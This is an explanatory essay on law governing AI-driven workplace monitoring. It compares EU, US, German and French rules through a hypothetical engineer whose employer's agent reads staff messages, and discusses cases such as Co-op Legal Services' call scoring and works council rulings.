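An employer that uses a high-risk system must tell the affected workers and their representatives beforehand. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A worker seriously affected by a resulting decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role in it. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the AI Act puts fewer duties on employers than on the systems' providers.

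Almost none of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment passed that summer, separate from the GDPR proposals, postponed them. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) notes that the Act will require human oversight of algorithmic management only from December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Vendors update agents so often that this exemption may not last long, though they could dispute which updates count as significant.

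The ban on inferring workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, and the delay does not affect it. It has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines limit it to emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. Software that detects anger in Ana's voice during a meeting is therefore illegal, but the ban does not cover an agent that reads her messages and reports that she is angry, even though her manager receives the same information. The distinction is hard to justify on grounds of reliability, because a sentence such as "I am furious about this" is better evidence of anger than a raised pitch.

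### When a general assistant becomes high-risk

The AI Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, contracts and advertising. Copilot and Slackbot are general assistants, but if a vendor advertises its assistant as a way to appraise staff, that purpose is high-risk. The vendor must then meet a provider's duties, while the employer has only a user's duties.

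Suppose instead that the vendor has done nothing of the kind, and Ana's firm sets up its own agent with standing instructions to rate every engineer. A company that changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The firm would then have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy, assess its conformity with the Act and register it. The original vendor must normally help with information, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A cautious vendor will put that in its terms, which would leave the firm with a provider's duties but little of the documentation needed to meet them.

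The hard case is the one that opened this section, in which one manager types one request. A single prompt probably does not change a product's purpose, and it would be strange if a manager could make his employer an AI provider by typing one. But if individual prompts never count, a firm could avoid the high-risk rules by installing no dedicated tool and letting managers write their own prompts. The sensible test is whether the firm organises or knowingly tolerates this use. Under that test, a firm has a good defence if it forbids the use and checks for it, but not if it circulates a prompt for appraisals. Until courts or regulators settle the point, Ana has a stronger case under the GDPR, because it covers what the firm does with her data, whatever the vendor intended.

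### Stricter rules for platforms

The EU has written much tougher rules for people who find work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Its Platform Work Directive covers them whether they are employees or self-employed. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the Commission urged them that day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

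A platform's automated systems may not process data about private conversations, including exchanges between workers or with their representatives. They may not process data about a person's emotional or psychological state, whether or not the data is biometric. They also may not infer a person's health or union membership, or predict whether someone will organise. If Ana delivered meals for a platform, its systems could not use what she told Ben or a guess that she was pregnant, and the platform could not argue that its need outweighed her privacy.

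A ban on whole categories of data means workers don't have to win an argument about proportionality. Such a ban is harder to apply to an agent that reads everything, because the agent has to process a message to find out that it is private. A platform can avoid this problem only by keeping its systems out of the channels where people talk to one another.

The directive also requires a person to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform may not punish staff for doing so.

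None of this protects Ana, because buying Copilot doesn't turn an ordinary employer into a platform. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) calls for similar rights in conventional jobs. It argues that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets, and that the AI Act misses tools outside its definition of AI. It cites an October survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized European companies said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring as a use. If the 36% covers only companies that use such tools, about 15% of all the companies surveyed use them to monitor performance.

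### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission intends to deal with ordinary employment in a Quality Jobs Act, but it has not yet proposed one. The responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped to propose it in early December. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission's headquarters ahead of publication, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions.

The Act's requirements are therefore not yet known. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) says the aims for algorithmic management are to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect workers from excessive monitoring. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* reported that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several instruments. Parliament asked in December 2025 for a directive on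 algorithmic management at work. The European Trade Union Confederation wants binding rules to keep a human in control, while BusinessEurope, which represents employers, warns against excessive regulation.

For Ana, the most useful provision would be a ban on processing private conversations, like the one platforms face. Aloisi and De Stefano call for a similar ban on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity. They also want employers to stay responsible for vendors' software, which would settle some of the uncertainty about general assistants. Even if the Commission publishes a proposal this month, Parliament and national governments would have to agree on it, and countries would then need time to adopt it.

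### California, Colorado and Illinois

American states have mostly approached automated decisions through discrimination and consumer privacy law. Three of them now have rules that could cover Ana's appraisal.

| State rules | In force | What they cover | What they require |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, civil rights | October 2025 | Systems that make or help people make employment decisions | No discrimination; records kept for four years |
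| California, privacy | January 2027 for automated decisions | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions | Notice, an explanation on request, and often a right to opt out or appeal to a person |
| Illinois | January 2026 | AI used in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other terms of work | Notice to staff; no discriminatory effect |
| Colorado | January 2027 | Technology that materially influences important decisions, including employment | Notice, an explanation of a bad outcome and a chance to ask for human review |

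Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in 2026 with the narrower law in the table.

The manager's signature matters in some of these states and not in others. In Illinois the firm must tell Ana that it uses AI for promotion decisions even if her manager rewrites every draft. It is also liable if the agent's ratings disadvantage pregnant women, even unintentionally, for instance because the women send fewer messages in weeks with medical appointments. California's civil rights rules likewise cover systems that only assist a human decision-maker. Its privacy rules, which bind larger businesses, exclude technology if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

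That definition is more exact than anything in Article 22. But it gives employers a reason to supervise only on paper, since a firm that can show it has a qualified reviewer does not have to offer notice, an opt-out or an appeal.

### Co-op Legal Services

In October 2026 a real employer defended its use of a system of this kind. Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funerals group, advises people on wills, probate and estates. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) summarises a Guardian report based on a whistleblower's account. Software from OpenAI records and analyses calls, assesses more than 50 aspects of each one and gives it a percentage score. Managers use the pass and fail results to analyse staff performance. One employee said this felt "really dystopian", in contrast to having calls listened to occasionally for compliance.

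The company replied that reviewing every conversation keeps standards consistent and allows better coaching. It had received no formal complaints, and a recent staff survey had contained no negative comments about the system. This is weak evidence that staff were content, since the system was only a couple of months old and critics may prefer talking to a newspaper to filing a formal complaint. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) reports that the system affects dozens of staff, that the Co-op calls it a support tool rather than a decision-maker, and that the company also uses the data to find ways to increase sales.

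Calling the software a support tool is a defence only against the claim that it makes automated decisions. Britain relaxed its version of the GDPR's Article 22 in early 2026, and now lets firms automate most significant decisions if they offer safeguards such as human intervention. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved. That would cover a warning triggered automatically by a run of failed calls, but not a Co-op manager using a failed call to start a conversation. The defence would not help under the EU's AI Act, which treats evaluating workers as high-risk whether or not the software makes decisions. However, that Act does not generally bind a British firm serving British clients.

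If the Co-op operated in the EU, its system might also fall under the emotions ban. The company says the system helps keep "empathy" at the heart of its service. The ban would probably make it illegal for the software to infer a call handler's feelings from tone of voice, but it doesn't cover judging empathy from the words of a transcript. It is unclear from Rose's account which the software does.

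The Co-op could have made a better argument, that scoring every call removes the luck of which calls a supervisor hears. Suppose a call handler does well on 80% of her calls and a supervisor listens to three a month. In about one month in ten, at least two of the three will be bad, and she will look like a poor performer.

Consistent errors remain, such as marking down a regional accent on every call. Occasional mistakes also add up when the software scores each call on 50 criteria. If it judged each criterion correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, 64% of calls would contain at least one mistake.

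Call-centre workers elsewhere in Britain describe similar problems. In Pannini and Benassi's research on telecoms and finance, 81.3% of those surveyed faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Workers reported unexplained falls in their scores and feared being penalised for their tone or accent. Union representatives said sentiment scores could change variable pay by up to 40%, which makes it hard to describe the scores as merely supporting a decision.

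### What a human reviewer has to do

Pannini and Benassi also found that workers felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct mistakes and staff could challenge scores. Firms that allow this may treat people better in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove that review caused the difference. But it fits the legal tests, which all require someone who can change the result.

Nobody can review every call and message. If 30 call handlers each took 20 ten-minute calls a day, listening to them all would occupy 13 people full time. Ana's manager would need 2,500 hours to read a year of messages from his team of ten, which is more than he works in a year. Reviewers have to focus on results that have consequences. A supervisor can listen to the calls behind a warning before issuing it, and a manager can check the messages behind any statement that affects someone's pay.

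The agent should link each statement in the draft to its evidence. Links help catch false statements but not omissions, because the draft cannot link to the project it left out. Even without an agent, BT's managers overlooked the message that supported Jack Caird. Ana is most likely to notice what is missing, so she should see the draft and respond to it before the rating reaches the pay table. Her manager should also write down a provisional rating before he opens the draft, because the draft's rating will influence his.

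A firm can test whether its managers are reviewing the agent's draft appraisals by counting how often they change something. If one draft in ten contains an error worth correcting, 1,000 appraisals should produce about 100 corrections, and a firm that finds three has managers who are mostly approving drafts without checking them. The count is no use for judging one manager with ten drafts, because there is a 35% chance that none of them needed changing. The firm could learn more by planting a few deliberate errors and seeing who catches them, provided it corrects them before they reach anyone's file.

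An hour of review for each of the firm's 1,000 employees would take half a working year and cost about $25,000 at a salary of $50,000. Managers cost more, and paying for their time would cancel part of the saving that made the agent attractive.

Human review can also make a fair result worse. A manager who resents Ana's plans could lower a rating that the agent had got right, and the law would count this as meaningful involvement. Requiring written reasons for every change would make such a motive harder to hide and give Ana something specific to contest.

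## Collective rights over monitoring

Ana can contest her own rating, but she can't decide whether her firm should run an agent that reads everyone's mail. Opting out individually wouldn't keep much of her mail from the agent either, because it can open her colleagues' copies. Suppose the firm lets staff exclude their mailboxes from the staffing agent, and 100 of the 1,000 do so, including Ana. If she writes to colleagues at random, the agent can still read nine in ten of her one-to-one emails. It misses an email to three colleagues only if all three have also opted out, which happens about one time in a thousand.

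Refusing monitoring also reveals information about an employee. Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 employees plan to leave, and 25 of them opt out, along with 75 of the other 950. A manager who sees the list of 100 can work out, without reading any messages, that each person on it has a 25% chance of planning to leave, five times the average. If everybody opted out, the manager would learn nothing from the list and the agent would have no mail to read. Labour law gives some rights to groups partly because an objection that is risky for one person may be safe when a thousand people make it together.

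### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors, farm workers and independent contractors, among others. The Act would protect Ana's salary comparison with her co-workers and a joint request by several engineers to switch off the staffing agent, but it generally doesn't protect an engineer who asks only on her own behalf.

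The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) applies the Act, and its general counsel decides which cases to prosecute. Abruzzo (2022), in *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees*, a memo she wrote as general counsel, summarised the Board's existing rulings. An employer breaks the law if it does any of the following:

- introduces monitoring in response to organising
- uses technology it already has to find out about organising
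- gives employees the impression that it is doing either

One employer broke the law by reviewing break-room camera footage to see employees handing out union literature. Another broke it by telling staff that voice-activated cameras were monitoring union activity. By the same reasoning, Ana's manager would break the law if he asked the staffing agent which employees had been talking about a union, even if he never acted on the answer.

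Employers have increasingly used monitoring or automated management to discourage organising. According to surveys of union organisers cited in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026), employers did so in 14% of union elections between 1999 and 2003 and in 32% between 2016 and 2021.

#### Organising on the company's email

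The Board's position on whether staff may use the firm's email to organise has changed with its membership. In Purple Communications (2014), the Board held that employees who already use work email may normally use it to organise in their own time. It reversed that decision in Caesars Entertainment (2019), so an employer may now limit its systems to business use if the rule does not single out union activity and staff have another reasonable way to reach one another. Abruzzo wanted the Board to return to the 2014 rule, but it did not do so during her term.

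Under the 2019 rule, a firm with a strict business-only policy can argue that a group message among Ana's colleagues about pay broke a valid workplace rule and so lost the Act's protection. Staff can move to private phones, but only if they have one another's numbers.

### An agent that nobody asked about unions

If the staffing agent can read all mail and any manager can question it, but no one has ever asked it about organising, the firm is probably not creating an unlawful impression of surveillance. The Board asks whether reasonable employees would assume from an employer's statement that the employer had put their protected activity under surveillance. An announcement that an agent will plan cover for absences does not mention such activity. In Purple Communications, the Board also accepted that employers may monitor email for ordinary management reasons and tell staff they are doing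 so, as long as they don't increase the monitoring during a union campaign or aim it at union supporters.

Employees can argue that the Board assumed in these rulings that spying takes some unusual effort. It looks for an employer that acts "out of the ordinary" to observe union activity. With an agent, a manager can search for union talk in one sentence, as easily as for a meeting date, and nobody outside the conversation can tell the two searches apart. The test for an unlawful impression of surveillance also depends on what employees would reasonably assume, whatever the employer intended. Employees who know that their manager can ask the agent anything might well assume that he has asked about the union. But by this argument, any firm whose IT administrators can open mailboxes would also be breaking the law, and the Board seems unlikely to go that far.

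Small changes in the facts could reverse the answer. Suppose the agent posts a weekly recap in the team's channel, and one week it mentions that several engineers have been comparing pay in direct messages. The staff have then learned from the firm's own software that the agent reads their private conversations. The firm could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody asked the agent for this information, because the firm set up the recap. It would have a much better defence if the engineers had compared pay in the company-wide channel, since employers are allowed to notice what employees do in the open.

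The manager may also learn by accident that the engineers have begun to share pay figures. If he was only asking about morale, his question was probably lawful. If he then asks for their names, he is looking for protected activity. He might type the two questions a minute apart, and only the employer's logs would record them. Employees normally have six months to file a charge. The Board can order an employer to stop, post a notice and reinstate people with back pay, but it can't fine the employer for spying.

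#### The withdrawn memo

Abruzzo proposed a broader rule that would have made the missing statement irrelevant. She planned to urge the Board to presume a violation whenever an employer's surveillance and management practices, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from exercising these rights. If the employer showed that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate need that it could not meet by less harmful means, the Board would weigh the two sides' interests. Even an employer that won would normally have to tell staff which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information.

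The staffing agent would have fared badly under that rule, because the firm could plan most cover from approved leave. An assistant limited to each user's own messages would have had a better chance. But a general counsel's memo only sets out how the general counsel intends to prosecute cases, and the Board did not adopt this one. According to the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos*, the agency rescinded it on 14 February 2025, after a change of administration. This ended the proposal, but the rulings that Abruzzo had summarised remained in force.

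#### Where there is a union

An employer whose staff have a union must also give the union information and bargain with it before introducing tracking technology, but after a genuine deadlock the employer can usually go ahead. In 2004 the Board held that the brewer Anheuser-Busch should have bargained before installing hidden cameras, but it did not reinstate workers who had lost their jobs over what the cameras recorded.

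### Germany's right to withhold consent

In Germany, employees in workplaces with at least five staff can elect a works council, which has legal rights in how the firm is run. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires the council's consent before an employer introduces technology designed to monitor staff's behaviour or performance. Courts have long interpreted this to cover any technology able to do such monitoring. If the employer and the council can't agree, the employer has to wait for a decision from a conciliation board with a neutral chair.

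If Ana's firm were in Hamburg and had a works council, the staffing agent's ability to report on staff would therefore be enough to bring it under the rule. A German court would not need to ask what reasonable employees assume about the agent or what managers have typed into it. Even Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, accepts that the rule covers any AI system that theoretically allows monitoring.

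The test is very broad. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court refused to exempt a spreadsheet that recorded attendance. In 2022 it applied the rule to Microsoft's office programs, and held that one central council could exercise the right for all of a company's sites because administrators could monitor every site from one place. Copilot runs on those programs, but no German court has yet settled whether the test covers it. The law firm CMS argues in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* that even automatic meeting minutes raise the issue, since they show which participant said what.

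#### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In the best-known German ruling on AI, the Hamburg Labour Court on 16 January 2024 refused a group works council's request to block ChatGPT. The employer had let staff use the tool through a web browser and had published guidelines for it. Staff had to open private accounts and pay for them.

Schulke and Papke, lawyers at the firm Littler, write in *Germany* that the court treated the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which don't need the council's consent. The employer had not installed ChatGPT and could not see into employees' private accounts, so it could not use them to monitor anyone. It could see browser records, but an existing agreement covered those. The council still had a right to be informed and consulted about AI, but that right did not entitle it to an injunction.

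Schulke and Papke expect a different result where the employer supplies the accounts, as it does with Copilot, Slackbot and the staffing agent. The ruling therefore helps few employers that want an agent to search their own messages. It also gives a firm in a hurry a reason to send staff to private accounts. Those accounts protect staff from monitoring by their employer, but they give outside vendors access to company messages, including other people's.

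Consent rights over software don't give unions a way to reach staff by email. Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer with at least 3,000 people on site on a typical day did not have to give a union employees' work email addresses (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2025). The union could still ask employees for them in person. The outcome is closer to Caesars Entertainment than the rest of German law would suggest.

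### France's duty to consult

French employers with at least 50 staff must inform and consult the works council before introducing means of monitoring employees, as Canale and Soulis note when discussing how firms should deploy their own detector. The council can hire an expert, mostly at the employer's expense, but the council's opinion does not bind the employer.

The council's power comes from its right to be consulted before a company introduces a tool. On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre, outside Paris, ruled on a company that had begun consulting its works council about several AI tools, then started a pilot before the council had given an opinion. The company called the pilot an experiment. The judge found that staff were already using the tools, so the company had in effect introduced them, and suspended the tools until the consultation was over. Companies often introduce agents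 through pilots, and under this ruling they can't use a pilot to avoid consultation.

The table sets out what each system would let staff do about the staffing agent.

| Setting | What brings the rule into play | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| United States, no union | Spying on organising, or giving the impression of it | File a charge afterwards |
| United States, union | Plans to introduce tracking technology | Demand information and bargaining first |
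| Germany, works council | Technology able to monitor staff | Withhold consent until there is an agreement or a conciliation ruling |
| France, works council | Technology that allows monitoring | Give an opinion first, and ask a judge to suspend the tool if the firm doesn't wait |

TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, describes a survey of over 6,000 managers in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). In the survey, 55% of American firms monitored workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe. Works councils may explain part of the gap, but so may the GDPR, and managers may be less frank about monitoring where it is more often illegal.

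### What agreements say

In early 2025, Hertel-Fernandez asked 1,634 American union members what their contracts required of employers that use electronic monitoring or automated tracking, and 38% reported at least one relevant term. The most common was notice before the employer introduces a tool (23%), followed by an explanation of how the employer will use the data (18%). Only 12% reported a right to correct the data. Another 42% did not know what their contract said, so if the other members answered correctly, the true share with some protection could be anywhere from 38% to 80%.

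Members whose contracts had such terms were more likely to report that they understood the tools and had a say in how employers used technology. That may be because unions that bargain over technology also talk to their members more. Terms limiting what employers collect showed no link with members' sense of influence. But members' sense of influence is a poor measure of a contract, because a limit on which mailboxes the agent can open would protect Ana even if she had never heard of it.

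A union can enforce the AI terms in its contract. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. Its members at Politico took management to arbitration over AI tools in the newsroom and won because their contract required 60 days' notice. The dispute concerned published text rather than staff messages, but a notice clause would work the same way for an agent with access to Slack. Spirit's flight attendants got their AI terms through a bankruptcy court instead.

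German agreements tend to cover how employers introduce technology as well as the technology itself. At Deutsche Telekom, management agreed to consult the works council before buying new technology and to set out its digital plans two years ahead. Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026) sets out the main elements of an AI agreement for employers in the technology industry. The Gemeinsame Arbeitsstelle RUB/IGM, an office that Ruhr University Bochum shares with the metalworkers' union, has published an annotated model agreement.

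The usual agreement lists the reports that a system may produce, which is hard to do for an agent because a manager can create a new report by asking for it. An agreement for Ana's firm would need to specify which mailboxes and channels the agent can read, who can change its standing instructions, what it may remember, and which questions managers may not ask. The parties would also need to reopen the agreement when the vendor adds a feature.

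The works council would then have to check that managers kept to the agreement. Suppose managers ask the agent 2,000 questions a month and 1% of those questions break the agreement. If the council reads a random sample of 100 each month, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one breach in a given month and a 95% chance over three months. Reading managers' questions is itself monitoring, so the agreement would have to cover that as well, perhaps by hiding managers' names until the council finds a breach.

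In 2023 the Federal Labour Court held that an employer and a works council cannot agree to bar judges from considering evidence in a dismissal case. If a search forbidden by their agreement turned up serious misconduct, the firm might still be able to use the evidence.

### Does consultation improve the result?

The most direct evidence comes from *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a 2025 OECD working paper by Milanez. She ran a laboratory experiment inside three German manufacturing firms, in which workers used a simulated algorithmic management system. She could alter the system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to design it, and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and make the work better.

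Aloisi and De Stefano cite the experiment as finding that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. This slightly overstates the result, which rests on participants' opinions of a simulation. Milanez calls for studies with more people, sectors and countries. The firms were also German, so their managers were used to dealing with representatives whose consent they often need. Employers that can ignore workers' representatives may compromise less readily. A factory system that sets the pace of work can also be adjusted to benefit both sides, but there is less room for compromise between a manager who wants to know who may resign and an engineer who wants to keep that private.

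Aloisi and De Stefano mainly argue that telling workers about a system shortly before it is installed gives them no real influence, and that collective bargaining has to cover its introduction and design. Pannini and Benassi's British evidence supports the first part, finding that call-centre representatives were often consulted only after the decision to adopt AI and had little say over pay or discipline.

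The second part of their argument is harder to establish. The Nanterre ruling gave a purely consultative body the power to halt a tool, while American bargaining can end in deadlock and leave the employer free to proceed. Whether the employer has to wait seems to matter most. Germany's consent right does the most to make the employer wait, but it covers only the monitoring, not the staffing cuts or targets that may follow from it. On that point, Aloisi and De Stefano have the stronger argument.

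### Delay, cost and people without representatives

Employers complain mainly about delay, with some justification, since even a spreadsheet can need a works council's consent. Suppose an assistant would save each of the 1,000 people at Ana's firm an hour a week. At $25 an hour, six months of negotiation would cost the firm $650,000 in lost time. But most of that saving would come from people searching their own messages, which a works council has little reason to oppose. The firm could agree on that use in a few weeks and negotiate later over whether managers can ask the assistant about staff. If it insists on having both at once, it causes much of the delay itself.

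Representatives can also bargain away what a minority cares about. A union might accept the staffing agent in exchange for a 3% raise, and most members might be glad of it. But Ana, who is pregnant, would lose more from that bargain than a colleague with nothing to hide. Collective agreements therefore work best when they add to individual rights, and European law already stops works councils from signing away the GDPR's protections.

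The most serious objection is that most workers have nobody to bargain for them. Nearly 90% of American workers, about 130 million people, have no union representation, according to Axios. Steffens, in testimony to Congress on AI and organising, said that 10% of workers are union members, although nearly 70% of Americans approve of unions. Of the union members Hertel-Fernandez surveyed, 38% said their contract has a term on monitoring. If they are right, such terms cover about 4% of the workforce. Works councils cover a larger share of workers, but fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have one. The EU's planned Quality Jobs Act could set minimum rights that don't depend on having representatives.

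A well-meaning American employer can't easily fill the gap alone. The same Act that protects organising also forbids employers to set up or control a body that deals with them over working conditions, because firms in the 1930s used staff committees they controlled to keep unions out. Ana's manager may ask his ten engineers what they think of the agent, but the firm would risk breaking the law if it created a standing committee of engineers to negotiate over what the agent may read.
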